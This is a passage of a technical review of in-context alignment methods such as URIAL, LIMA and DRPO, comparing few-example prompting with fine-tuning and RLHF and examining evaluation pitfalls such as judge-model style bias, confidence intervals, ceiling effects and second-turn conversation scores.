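Three random SkillMix examples beat URIAL's three carefully written ones by more than 4 points on both models. On MT-Bench, they matched URIAL on Mistral and beat it on Llama. A re-test that uses only the standard URIAL prompt will therefore understate what in-context alignment can do. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the SkillMix examples and the answers the models were compared against, so the examples may demonstrate the style that scores well on the test.

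The quality of the examples matters too. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with random examples from Evol-Instruct, a set of 70,000 used to train the WizardLM models. Scores were significantly lower than with SkillMix at every number of examples tested, and three Evol-Instruct examples did worse than URIAL's three.

Picking the hardest examples does not reliably find the most helpful ones. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) ranked the examples in each of its datasets by how difficult they were for the model to follow and by how much they helped as demonstrations, and the two rankings overlapped only partly.

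On some other tasks, scores keep rising for longer as examples are added. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), performance on datasets of open-ended tasks tended to improve consistently as the number of random examples grew from 4 to 128. The paper attributes this to longer answers, which give the model more to learn from. But SkillMix answers are also long, so length can't fully explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that examples from one dataset all demonstrate much the same task, whereas a general assistant's next question may have little in common with any of its examples.

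*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that performance peaked and then declined as the number of examples grew on all four base models tested, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In a separate test of two Qwen2.5 models with long context windows, accuracy dropped sharply beyond 900 examples. The position of the peak depends on the model and the task, so a re-test should try several numbers of examples.

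### Searching for good examples

Instead of adding examples at random, Zhao and colleagues also searched for ones that work well. They used a greedy search, which makes the best available choice at each step without going back to revise earlier choices:

1. Draw 100 random candidates from SkillMix.
2. Add each candidate in turn to URIAL's three examples, which gives 100 different prompts.
3. Run every prompt on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and keep the one with the highest first-turn score.
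4. Drop the candidates that scored below a threshold, then repeat the process to find a fifth example and a sixth.
5. Score the chosen prompts again with GPT-4, the usual MT-Bench judge.

| Prompt | Mistral, MT-Bench | Llama, MT-Bench | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Llama, AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 7.00 | 6.95 | 8.22 | 7.28 |
| URIAL + 1 chosen example | 7.52 | 7.61 | 7.53 | 8.61 |
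| URIAL + 2 chosen examples | 7.47 | 7.77 | 7.78 | 8.16 |
| URIAL + 3 chosen examples | 7.43 | 7.81 | 8.55 | 8.19 |

One well-chosen example raised the MT-Bench score as much as dozens of random ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt closed 35% of the gap between the bare and tuned models. One chosen example raised that to 67%, and three raised it to 77%.

These figures are probably too high, because the search chose its examples on the same 80 questions used for the final score. Even if all 100 candidates were equally good and their scores differed only through random error, the best would still score about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Using a different judge for the search reduces the risk of fitting one judge's quirks, but an example that happens to suit these questions will suit them under either judge.

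AlpacaEval 2.0 is a useful check because the search never used its questions. The gains were much smaller there than on MT-Bench. Llama's win rate rose from 7.28% to 8.61% with one chosen example and was 8.19% with three. Mistral's fell with one or two and rose slightly with three. All of these prompts did worse than a prompt with three random SkillMix examples and none of URIAL's. This suggests that much of the MT-Bench gain was specific to MT-Bench, and that URIAL's examples may lower scores on AlpacaEval 2.0.

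The chosen examples don't transfer reliably between models either. Zhao and colleagues ran another search on Mistral-7B-v0.2 with Evol-Instruct and tried the selected examples on two other base models. Adding three examples raised the score of a 4-bit Mixtral-8x22B from 8.28 to 8.58, but lowered the score of a long-context version of Llama-2-7B from 5.19 to 5.10.

As with sampling settings, a re-test can avoid most of these problems by using separate development questions to choose the pool, the number of examples and the examples themselves for each base model. The testers then run the chosen prompt once on the remaining questions. It also helps to report the average and spread over several random draws of examples, since a single set may score well by luck.

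### Prompting and training on the same examples

Zhao and colleagues compared prompting with SFT on equal data, using SkillMix examples for both. They trained each base model on as few as 3 to as many as 4,000 examples, and compared the results with those from prompts containing up to the maximum number of examples that fit.

On Mistral-7B-v0.2, prompting and SFT had almost identical first-turn scores up to 50 examples. SFT kept improving with more examples, but the prompt couldn't fit any more. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting scored higher from 3 to 30 examples, and SFT needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt. Prompting is therefore at least as good as SFT on single-turn questions for someone with only a few dozen good examples, but SFT is probably the better choice for someone with thousands.

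*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* reports a similar result. Three examples in a prompt matched tuning on 5,000 examples, and with more data, tuning again kept improving while prompting got worse.

Zhao and colleagues might have gotten better results from SFT with more tuning. They used one learning rate for each model (0.000002 for Mistral and 0.000004 for Llama) and always tested the last checkpoint. The LIMA team used a higher starting rate and picked its checkpoint by hand, using development questions. If SFT on a few examples is sensitive to these choices, the prompt's lead over SFT on Llama could shrink.

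Better data helped both methods. SFT on Evol-Instruct did worse than SFT on SkillMix, though the difference was much smaller on Llama-3.1-8B than on Mistral. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a better base model can partly make up for weaker training data.

The two methods can score similarly while changing the model in different ways. Zhao and colleagues measured how far each method moved Mistral's next-token probabilities from those of the bare model on 25 SkillMix answers. With URIAL, the difference was large only for the first few tokens and then fell to nearly zero. After SFT on three examples, it persisted throughout the answer, and it was larger after training on 4,000. A prompt seems mostly to help the model start the answer in the right way, after which the text already written leads it to continue that way.

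### Having a model write the prompt

*Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (Singla, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced DRPO, a method that automates the writing of both the examples and the rules. It starts with 16 example questions and answers, three of them from URIAL. GPT-4 Turbo selects the relevant criteria for each question, grades the answer on them and rewrites it. DRPO keeps several of the best versions at each step. It then improves the rules in the same way, testing them on questions from a set of 180. For each user question, it retrieves the two most similar examples.

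Singla and colleagues used URIAL's own test with a newer, stricter judge, and left out safety because every method scored highly on it. The averages, out of 5, are:

| Model | Base, basic prompt | Base, URIAL | Base, DRPO | Tuned, basic prompt | Tuned, DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.10 | 3.56 | 4.06 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Llama-2-70B | 2.02 | 3.97 | 4.23 | 4.07 | 4.36 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.83 | 3.78 | 3.88 | 4.07 | 4.40 |

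DRPO beat URIAL on all three base models, though the URIAL result for Llama-3-8B may be a copying error, since all six of its published numbers match those for the tuned Mistral-7B with URIAL. Singla and colleagues claim that base models with DRPO outperform their tuned versions, which is true of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B but not of Llama-3-8B, the newest of the three. When the tuned versions also get a DRPO prompt, one base model ties with its tuned version and the other two lose.

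Some of the 180 development questions came from AlpacaEval and LIMA, which also supply most of the test questions. One version of GPT-4 Turbo wrote the prompts and another graded the answers. Both could inflate DRPO's scores, so a re-test should use a different judge and questions from another source.

The results of removing parts of the prompt are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' findings about the rules. Replacing DRPO's optimised rules with a basic instruction lowered Llama-2-70B's score only from 4.23 to 4.17, but removing the examples lowered it to 3.63. More examples didn't necessarily help, and the tuned Mistral-7B scored best with two.

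### Smaller models and other languages

Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, tested URIAL on models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters, in English, Spanish, French and Basque. They translated the original test into Spanish and French and had native speakers correct it. For Basque, they used an existing adaptation and Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to the language. The scores are averages out of 5, without safety:

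| Model and language | Bare base | URIAL | Tuned | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, English | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 | 32% |
| EuroLLM 9B, English | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 | 96% |
| EuroLLM 1.7B, English | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 | 80% |
| Latxa 3.1 8B, Basque | 2.98 | 3.99 | 4.57 | 64% |

The 34% for Llama 3.1 8B is close to the 35% from Zhao and colleagues' MT-Bench scores for the same model. By this measure, URIAL does far better on EuroLLM, probably partly because the tuned EuroLLM models had no preference training and are easier to match.

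URIAL closes nearly the same share of the gap between the bare and tuned models on the small Llama as on the larger one, so the prompt seems to help both about equally in relative terms. Ponce and Etchegoyhen conclude that smaller models benefit less from in-context learning, and URIAL does trail the tuned model by more on the small Llama (1.50 points, compared with 0.77). But the bare small model is also much worse, and tuning seems to make up for more of its weakness.

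Language has a less consistent effect. With three examples, URIAL nearly matched the tuned EuroLLM 9B in English but trailed it by 0.36 in Spanish and 0.32 in French. On Llama, the gap was no larger in Spanish (0.68) or French (0.70) than in English.

More examples helped here as well, up to a point. Ponce and Etchegoyhen had GPT-4 write extra examples and tried 6, 12 and 24. In English, 12 cut Llama 3.1 8B's shortfall from 0.76 to 0.48 and put EuroLLM 9B slightly ahead of its tuned version. In French, six worked best overall. The small Llama did best with six and was worse with 12 than with three. With 24, the small EuroLLM broke down on everything except safety, probably because the prompt took up too much of its 4,096-token context window.

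Average scores can also hide unusable answers. Ponce and Etchegoyhen counted answers that ran on until they hit the length limit or contained unrequested code. The bare Llama 3.2 1B produced one or the other 23.75% of the time. URIAL reduced this to 13.40%, and the tuned version failed even less often.

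## Scoring the answers and deciding what counts as a match

Scoring the same answers with a different method can change which model ranks higher, as well as the size of the gap between models.

### Three ways to score an answer

In a preference test, such as LIMA's main test or AlpacaEval, a person or a judge model picks the better of two answers. A good win rate can show that people like a few-example model's answers about as much as an RLHF model's. This is reasonable to measure, since RLHF trains models to give answers people prefer. But an evaluator can pick a favourite without knowing whether either answer is true.

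In a rating test, such as URIAL's or MT-Bench, the judge grades each answer on its own. Ratings make it easy to compare many models and can cover helpfulness, clarity and factuality separately, but they are still the judge's impressions.

Testers can also check each answer against a known one, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. This shows whether a few-example model is right as often as an RLHF model, regardless of how confident its answers sound. The method only works for questions with known answers, and it doesn't measure how clear or polite an explanation is.

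The original case for URIAL and LIMA rested on preferences and ratings. Zhou and colleagues supported their use of GPT-4 as a judge by measuring how often it and human annotators agreed on 50 comparisons. A pair of annotators got one point for the same verdict and half a point if only one called a tie. Crowd workers scored 82% with each other and 78% with GPT-4, while the researchers scored 78% with each other and 79% with GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore agreed with people about as much as they agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that either preferred correct answers.

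### When the judge prefers the less accurate model

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested preference and accuracy on the same questions. They fine-tuned the Llama-3-8B base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. The tasks were GSM8K mathematics and multi-hop questions, which require chaining two facts together. For example, to answer what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*, the model has to identify Shirley Temple and then name her post.

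On GSM8K, the LIMA version got 14.7% of the problems right and the task version got 46.5%. GPT-4o, using the judging prompt from the LIMA study, nevertheless preferred the LIMA version's answer 84.4% of the time. (The published percentages for this comparison don't quite add up to 100, so the figure may be slightly off.)

These numbers imply that GPT-4o preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of the problems, and probably more. The task version was right on 46.5% of the problems, and GPT-4o failed to prefer the LIMA version on only 15.6%, so it must have preferred the LIMA version on at least 30.9% while the task version was right. The LIMA version was right on at most 14.7% of all problems. Even if all of those were among the 30.9%, the LIMA version would still be wrong on the remaining 16%.

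Style probably explains this. The GSM8K training answers are terse, with a short sub-question, a line of arithmetic, and the final number after a marker. LIMA's examples teach a model to explain things like a helpful assistant. The judge, GPT-4o, saw the problem and the two answers but no answer key. It can solve most school mathematics problems, so it probably could have caught many of these errors if it had checked.

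The accuracy gap may also partly reflect how the answers were formatted. Training on GSM8K teaches a model to put its final number where scoring software reads it, and some of the LIMA version's "wrong" answers may have contained the right number somewhere else. Anyone repeating this test should read a sample of the answers marked wrong.

On the multi-hop questions, GPT-4o preferred the version that also scored higher against the answer key. The LIMA version got 21% right and the task version 36%. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version's answers 20% of the time and the task version's 57%, with no preference in the remaining 23%. Formatting is less of a concern here because GPT-4o checked each answer against the key and could accept different wording. With only 100 questions, the true accuracy gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 27 points.

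A judge's preference can therefore agree with accuracy on one task and contradict it on another, and you can't tell which has happened without an answer key. Neither model had preference training, so the experiment doesn't show how LIMA's examples compare with RLHF.

Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar split in *LIMIT*. They fine-tuned two open models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, separately on LIMA's examples and on sets of 56,000 to 59,000 more conventional ones. GPT-4 preferred the 30B LIMA model to its conventionally trained counterpart 60.7% of the time. On standard benchmarks, which mostly have short factual answers, the LIMA models scored higher than the base models but lower than the models trained on the larger sets.

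The number of examples doesn't explain this result. A random 1,000 examples from the larger set gave MPT-30B about the same benchmark score as all 56,200, and GPT-4 rated the LIMA model's answers better than that version's 79.5% of the time. Training on both sets of 1,000 examples together gave good results on both kinds of test. Jha and colleagues noticed that the LIMA models wrote longer answers with more bullet points, but they didn't measure whether length explained GPT-4's ratings. They trained each model only once, so chance variation between runs could explain some of the differences.

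### What judge models reward

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied what influences a judge's verdict, using Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of 500 questions in which a judge compares each model's answers with GPT-4's. Four judge models gave an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five qualities. Across the tested models, the style score had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, where 1 is the maximum, compared with 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style decides the verdict, since a judge that favors an answer overall may also give it higher scores on most qualities.

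More direct evidence comes from a test in which the research team altered the top-scoring model's answers and had them judged again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by only 13%, while making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63% and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The comparison is a bit uneven, because sarcasm affects every sentence and the error affects only one, but most users would still care more about whether an answer is correct than whether it is polite.

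The judge in that test was GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and a stronger one might catch more errors. Telling the judge to work out its own answer first may not help much, because removing that instruction from Arena-Hard-Auto barely changed GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. It seems safer to give the judge the correct answer or to check the responses with software.

Judges may also exaggerate the benefits of preference training. Feuer and colleagues took three models that had SFT and measured how their scores changed after DPO:

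| SFT data | Judge's score | World knowledge | Following instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The last three columns come from SOS-Bench, Feuer and colleagues' collection of existing tests with known answers. The judge's score rose and the world knowledge score fell every time. A few-example method could therefore trail a preference-trained model by a wide margin on the judge's score and still match it on world knowledge, so the judge's bias doesn't always favour the few-example side.

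SOS-Bench has no published score for LIMA alone, although Feuer and colleagues list it among the methods they discuss. Their general finding conflicts with LIMA's "less is more" message, because the size of the SFT dataset and the variety of its prompts best predicted a good score, except on the judge-scored test.

Both findings may be right. Zhou and colleagues based their claim about quantity on ChatGPT's helpfulness grades, from 1 to 6, for answers from 7-billion-parameter models. These grades could level off after a few thousand examples while accuracy keeps rising. But the datasets Feuer and colleagues compared also differ in content and quality, so the effect of size is hard to isolate. *WildChat-50m* (2025) describes an SFT mix that outperformed the one for Tülu 3 with 40% as many examples, so a larger dataset isn't always better.

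### What counts as a match

LIMA's answers were "equal or preferred" to GPT-4's in 43% of cases and lost in the other 57%. The 43% counts wins and ties together, so it would be the same if LIMA had won all of those comparisons or tied them all. Against Bard, LIMA did at least as well in 58% of cases but lost more often than it won.

Testers should therefore report wins, ties and losses separately. Subtracting losses from wins gives a score that is zero when two models are equally good. LIMA's score against GPT-4 is −14 points at best, and lower if there were any ties.

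Another common mistake is to call two models equal because the difference between them is not statistically significant. A small test will miss all but the largest differences, so anyone could "match" RLHF by asking very few questions. A better approach is to decide before the test how large a shortfall would be too small to matter. This is the margin, *m*. The testers then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the few-example model's score minus the tuned model's score, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data:

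- If the whole interval is above −*m*, the few-example model matches the tuned one to within the margin.
- If the whole interval is below −*m*, it falls short.
- If the interval includes −*m*, the test can't settle the question.

The right margin for a match depends on the ability being tested. Half a point on a ten-point chat rating may not matter much, but a few extra harmful answers per hundred requests probably would. A match applies only to the ability and tuned model tested, so it doesn't justify a general claim about RLHF.

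### How much 80 questions can show

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A different sample would have given a somewhat different average, and the standard error estimates by how much:

SE = s / √n,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of how much they vary between questions) and *n* is the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

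When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting one score from the other on each question and using the standard deviation of those differences. Models tend to score low on the same questions, and the subtraction removes much of this shared variation.

Suppose that, across MT-Bench's 80 conversations, the differences between two models' scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. This is an assumption for illustration and not a published figure. It would be true if each model's scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.5. The standard error is then 2.5 / √80, or 0.28, and the interval extends 0.55 points each way. Here is what that means for some of the gaps in Zhao and colleagues' results:

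| Comparison on MT-Bench | Gap | 95% interval | Clearly above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 over URIAL | 0.18 | −0.37 to 0.73 | No |
| URIAL over the bare Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 0.39 | −0.16 to 0.94 | No |
| One chosen example added to URIAL, Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 0.52 | −0.03 to 1.07 | No |
| URIAL over the bare Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.15 to 1.25 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 over URIAL | 1.37 | 0.82 to 1.92 | Yes |

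With a margin of 0.5 points, URIAL falls short of the v0.2 tuned model. Against v0.1, the gap is only 0.18 points, but 80 questions are too few to confirm a match, because URIAL could be up to 0.73 points worse.

The assumed standard deviation matters for the gaps in the middle of the table. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the interval would extend 0.33 points each way, and URIAL's lead over the bare Mistral model would be clear. With 3.5, the 0.70 gap on Llama would be in doubt. In both cases, the gap of 0.18 would remain unresolved and the gap of 1.37 would remain clear. Publishing the score for every question would let readers calculate the interval without guessing the standard deviation.

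When scores are averaged over both turns of each MT-Bench conversation, *n* is still 80, not 160, because the two turns are not independent. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping can understate the standard error by a factor of three on some tests.

An 80% chance of detecting a true gap *g* requires about (2.8 × *s* / *g*)² questions. With the same assumed standard deviation of 2.5, that is about 320 questions for a gap of 0.39 and 1,500 for a gap of 0.18. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for new tests, based on an example in which detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969.

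Sampling several answers to each question also helps, since a single answer depends partly on luck. In Miller's example, where answers are right or wrong and the questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. He advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more between questions.

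### Ceiling effects

More questions won't help if answers already score near the top of the scale. On URIAL's five-point test, Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 after tuning. If the grades are whole numbers, every grade below 5 loses at least one point, so at least 74% of the grades with URIAL and at least 67% of those after tuning were 5s. When both answers to a question get a 5, the scores can't show which was better, so a real difference between the models shrinks or disappears in the averages.

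A stricter judge spreads the scores out. When Singla and colleagues used one, URIAL's score on Llama-2-70B fell to 3.97. URIAL also trailed the tuned versions of Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B by 0.10 each, although it had led both in the original test. The lack of safety questions and a different prompt for the tuned models may also have contributed. But URIAL's original lead was clearly too fragile to show that three examples work better than tuning.

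Testers can check for a ceiling effect by reporting the share of answers that got the top grade. If that share is high for both models, they need harder questions, a stricter scoring guide or direct comparisons between the answers. Tests with known answers have the same problem when both models get nearly everything right.

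## Testing conversation beyond the first turn

People usually follow their first question by asking for changes, adding details they forgot or pointing out mistakes, so a useful assistant has to connect each new message with the earlier ones. The original URIAL and LIMA studies contain very little evidence about how well few-example methods do this, and later tests suggest it is one of their clearest weaknesses.

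### What the original studies tried

URIAL handles a conversation by treating earlier turns as additional examples. After each answer, the software appends the user's message and the model's reply to the prompt, under the same headings as the three written examples, and then adds the next message. Lin and colleagues illustrated this with one four-message chat using Llama-2-7B but reported no scores for it. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023), an earlier note on prompting base models with retrieved examples, had listed multi-turn dialogue as an open question.

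In the URIAL chat, the model gave a recipe for a Bloody Mary, suggested ways to make it more special, accepted the user's thanks and proposed names for the drink. It stayed on topic, but it opened three of its four replies with "Hello!", and one of the new names it suggested was "The Bloody Mary". All three examples in the URIAL prompt also begin with a greeting. The chat shows that a base model can hold a conversation, but the repeated greetings hint at a problem that later tests measured.

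Zhou and colleagues held ten live conversations with LIMA, whose 1,000 training examples were all single-turn, and graded each reply as a fail, a pass or excellent. LIMA often referred sensibly to earlier messages, but in six of the ten conversations it failed to follow the user's prompt within three interactions.

They then collected 30 dialogues. They wrote ten themselves and adapted the other 20 from Stack Exchange comment chains, which they edited to fit the assistant's style. They trained a new model from the LLaMA base on all 1,030 examples and held ten more conversations based on the same prompts.

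| | LIMA, 1,000 examples | LIMA with 30 dialogues added |
|---|---|---|
| Replies graded | 42 | 46 |
| Failures | 15 (36%) | 1 (2%) |
| Excellent replies | 45.2% | 76.1% |

In one conversation, the user asked where the inventor of a time machine would travel first, then asked for the answer as a fictional essay. The original LIMA repeated much of its previous answer and added a paragraph about the machine being unreliable. The new version wrote a story about landing in ancient Egypt and meeting the adviser Imhotep.

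When each conversation was judged as a whole, the new version was significantly better in seven and tied in three. If the two versions were equally good, one of them would win all seven decided conversations only about 1.6% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers held the conversations and graded the replies themselves, and a user who knows which model is which can easily make the conversation harder or easier for it. One failure in 46 replies is also compatible with a true failure rate above 10%.

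Zhou and colleagues argue that such a large gain from 30 examples supports the superficial alignment hypothesis. This is plausible, but the gain doesn't show that LIMA converses as well as a model trained with RLHF, because the test didn't include one.

### Nine base models with URIAL

Zhao and colleagues used MT-Bench's 80 two-turn conversations to compare nine base models, each given the URIAL prompt, with the tuned versions from the same developers. Seven of the nine URIAL scores come from AI2's published results.

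| Base model | Turn 1, URIAL | Turn 1, tuned | Turn 1 gap | Turn 2, URIAL | Turn 2, tuned | Turn 2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 1.39 | 3.91 | 5.91 | 2.00 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | −0.24 | 6.61 | 7.03 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 1.45 | 4.65 | 7.42 | 2.77 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 1.25 | 5.09 | 8.51 | 3.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 1.32 | 5.31 | 7.73 | 2.42 |
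| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | −0.18 | 5.86 | 6.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 1.07 | 5.55 | 7.21 | 1.66 |
| Mixtral-8x22B (4-bit) | 8.28 | 8.78 | 0.50 | 7.14 | 8.25 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 1.00 | 5.04 | 9.03 | 3.99 |
| Mean | 7.29 | 8.13 | 0.84 | 5.46 | 7.50 | 2.04 |

URIAL won the first turn on two of the nine models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both among the three that Lin and colleagues used in their original study. It lost the second turn and the two-turn average on all nine, though the average was close on Llama-2-70B (7.11 against 7.20).

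The mean gap between URIAL and the tuned models grew from 0.84 points on the first turn to 2.04 on the second. The tuned models scored about 0.6 points lower on the second turn on average, so the follow-up questions are probably harder. With URIAL, scores dropped by about 1.8 points, three times as much.

If scores vary between questions as much as assumed earlier, a 95% interval on 80 questions extends about 0.55 points each way. Seven of the nine second-turn gaps are therefore clearly above zero, but those on Llama-2-70B (0.42) and Mistral-7B-v0.1 (0.53) are not.

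The second-turn scores don't fit well with Lin and colleagues' argument that URIAL works best with a strong base model. Llama-3-70B is a stronger base model than Llama-2-70B, but with URIAL it scored 5.09 on the second turn, while Llama-2-70B scored 6.61. The gap between base and tuned models was by far the largest for GPT-4, where GPT-4-Base scored 5.04 and the tuned model scored 9.03.

Averaged over both turns, GPT-4-Base with URIAL scored 5.93 on MT-Bench's humanities questions, while Llama-2-7B with URIAL scored 8.08. The much larger model probably doesn't know less about the humanities, so it more likely scored lower because something went wrong in how it continued the conversation. Reading a sample of its second-turn answers would probably show what went wrong.

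### Why the second turn suffers

Zhao and colleagues suggest that URIAL does badly on the second turn because its examples contain no conversations. The real conversation goes under the same headings as the three unrelated example questions, so nothing clearly marks where the examples stop and the conversation starts. A model that continues this pattern will tend to treat each new question as unrelated to the one before.

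More single-turn examples made the second turn worse, as we would expect if this is right. The URIAL examples raised Mistral-7B-v0.2's first-turn score but lowered its second-turn score. Adding dozens of random single-turn examples from the SkillMix dataset lowered the second-turn score further, until it was below that of the bare base model. Someone who chooses a prompt by its first-turn score may therefore pick one that works poorly in conversation.

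Even the standard three examples barely help on the second turn. On Llama-3.1-8B, the bare model scored 5.17, URIAL scored 5.31, and the tuned version scored 7.73. The prompt therefore closed about 5% of the gap, compared with 35% on the first turn. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the second-turn score fell slightly, from 5.68 to 5.55.

The examples also hurt a model that can already converse. The tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 7.18 on the second turn with no added prompt and 7.15 with URIAL's rules alone. Adding one or two examples to the rules lowered the score to about 6.8, and using the full URIAL prompt lowered it to 6.48. The full prompt therefore reduced the second-turn score by 0.70 points, about twice as much as it reduced the first-turn score.

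Models seem to use the conversation history as another example. When the prompt contained the example questions without answers, the tuned Mistral model scored only 4.29 on the first turn but 6.06 on the second. By then the history contained one complete question and answer, and Zhao and colleagues think this pair showed the model what to do.

#### The same examples in training

Single-turn examples have the opposite effect in SFT. When Zhao and colleagues trained on SkillMix examples, none of which contains a follow-up question, the second-turn score rose as they added examples, and on Mistral it nearly matched the tuned model's score. SFT beat prompting on the second turn for both base models, even at example counts where prompting did as well or better on the first turn.

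Single-turn examples teach a model a single-turn pattern when they appear in its prompt, but not necessarily when it is trained on them. A likely reason is that training normally presents each example as a separate text. The model learns how to answer a question, but it doesn't see a series of unrelated questions, so it doesn't learn to ignore what came before. When a user later asks a follow-up, the model can still draw on the many conversations in its pretraining text.

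For an assistant that people will actually talk to, SFT therefore seems to be the better choice, even with only a few dozen examples.

#### Adding conversations to the prompt

The most direct test of the explanation is to put conversations in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o add a follow-up question and answer to each of URIAL's three examples, making them two-turn conversations. They also tried keeping the original single-turn examples and adding three or six two-turn conversations based on SkillMix. In some runs, they put a label above each group, such as "Here are 3 multi-turn examples:".

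| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, turn 1 | Mistral-7B-v0.2, turn 2 | Llama-3.1-8B, turn 1 | Llama-3.1-8B, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare base model) | 6.52 | 5.68 | 6.25 | 5.17 |
| URIAL | 6.99 | 5.55 | 6.95 | 5.31 |
| URIAL rewritten with two turns | 7.18 | 5.68 | 7.31 | 6.44 |
| URIAL + 3 two-turn examples | 7.46 | 5.88 | 7.21 | 6.43 |
| URIAL + 3 two-turn examples, labelled | 7.20 | 6.31 | 7.22 | 6.71 |
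| URIAL + 6 two-turn examples | 7.18 | 5.89 | 7.14 | 6.26 |
| URIAL + 6 two-turn examples, labelled | 7.24 | 5.78 | 6.89 | 6.33 |
| Tuned version, no URIAL prompt | 8.06 | 7.21 | 8.27 | 7.73 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, rewriting the prompt's examples as two-turn conversations raised the second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, halfway between the bare model's score and the tuned model's. The best prompt, which added three conversations and labels, scored 6.71, or 60% of the way. The extra text alone probably doesn't explain these gains, since adding more single-turn examples lowers the second-turn score.

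The results on Mistral are weaker. Rewriting the examples only brought the second-turn score back up to the bare model's. The best prompt scored 6.31, which is 41% of the way to the tuned version's score. Doubling the number of added conversations from three to six didn't help on either model.

The labels tell the model which part of the prompt consists of examples. With three added conversations, the labels raised the second-turn score by 0.43 on Mistral and 0.28 on Llama, which fits the idea that models confuse the examples with the conversation. But with six, they lowered the score by 0.11 on Mistral and raised it by only 0.07 on Llama. All of these differences are small enough to be noise in a test of 80 questions.

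A fair re-test should therefore give URIAL two-turn examples. Even with these examples, the tuned versions of Mistral and Llama still led on the second turn, by 0.90 and 1.02 points. The real leads may be slightly larger, because URIAL's scores of 6.31 and 6.71 are the best from several prompts tested on the same questions. Zhao and colleagues' examples stopped at two turns, so it is unclear whether such examples would help with the fifth or tenth message.

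### LIMA's examples against RLHF

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, made a comparison missing from the LIMA paper. They fine-tuned Llama-2 base models of three sizes on LIMA's examples and compared them on MT-Bench with Llama-2-chat, which was built from the same base models using RLHF. They also tested both URIAL and SFT on about 56,000 examples that GPT-4 had written for the Alpaca dataset. They trained with QLoRA, which stores the base model in compressed form and trains a small set of added weights.

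| Method | 7B, turn 1 | 7B, turn 2 | 13B, turn 1 | 13B, turn 2 | 70B, turn 1 | 70B, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare base model | 2.75 | 1.74 | 2.96 | 2.05 | 4.05 | 2.88 |
| URIAL | 4.39 | 2.31 | 4.71 | 2.78 | 6.34 | 4.34 |
| SFT on LIMA's examples | 4.10 | 2.61 | 4.86 | 2.78 | 5.85 | 3.50 |
| SFT on Alpaca | 5.45 | 2.59 | 5.95 | 2.68 | 6.64 | 3.03 |
| Llama-2-chat (RLHF) | 6.54 | 4.88 | 6.71 | 5.05 | 6.65 | 5.98 |

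On the first turn, the gap between models trained on LIMA's examples and models trained with RLHF narrowed as the base model got larger, from 2.44 points at 7B to 1.85 at 13B and 0.80 at 70B. On the second turn, the gap was 2.27 points at both 7B and 13B and 2.48 at 70B, so a larger base model didn't narrow it. Someone who tested the 70B models on only the first turn could conclude that LIMA's approach nearly works and miss the much larger gap on the second.

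At 70B, the Alpaca model nearly matched Llama-2-chat on the first turn, 6.64 to 6.65, but scored half as much on the second.

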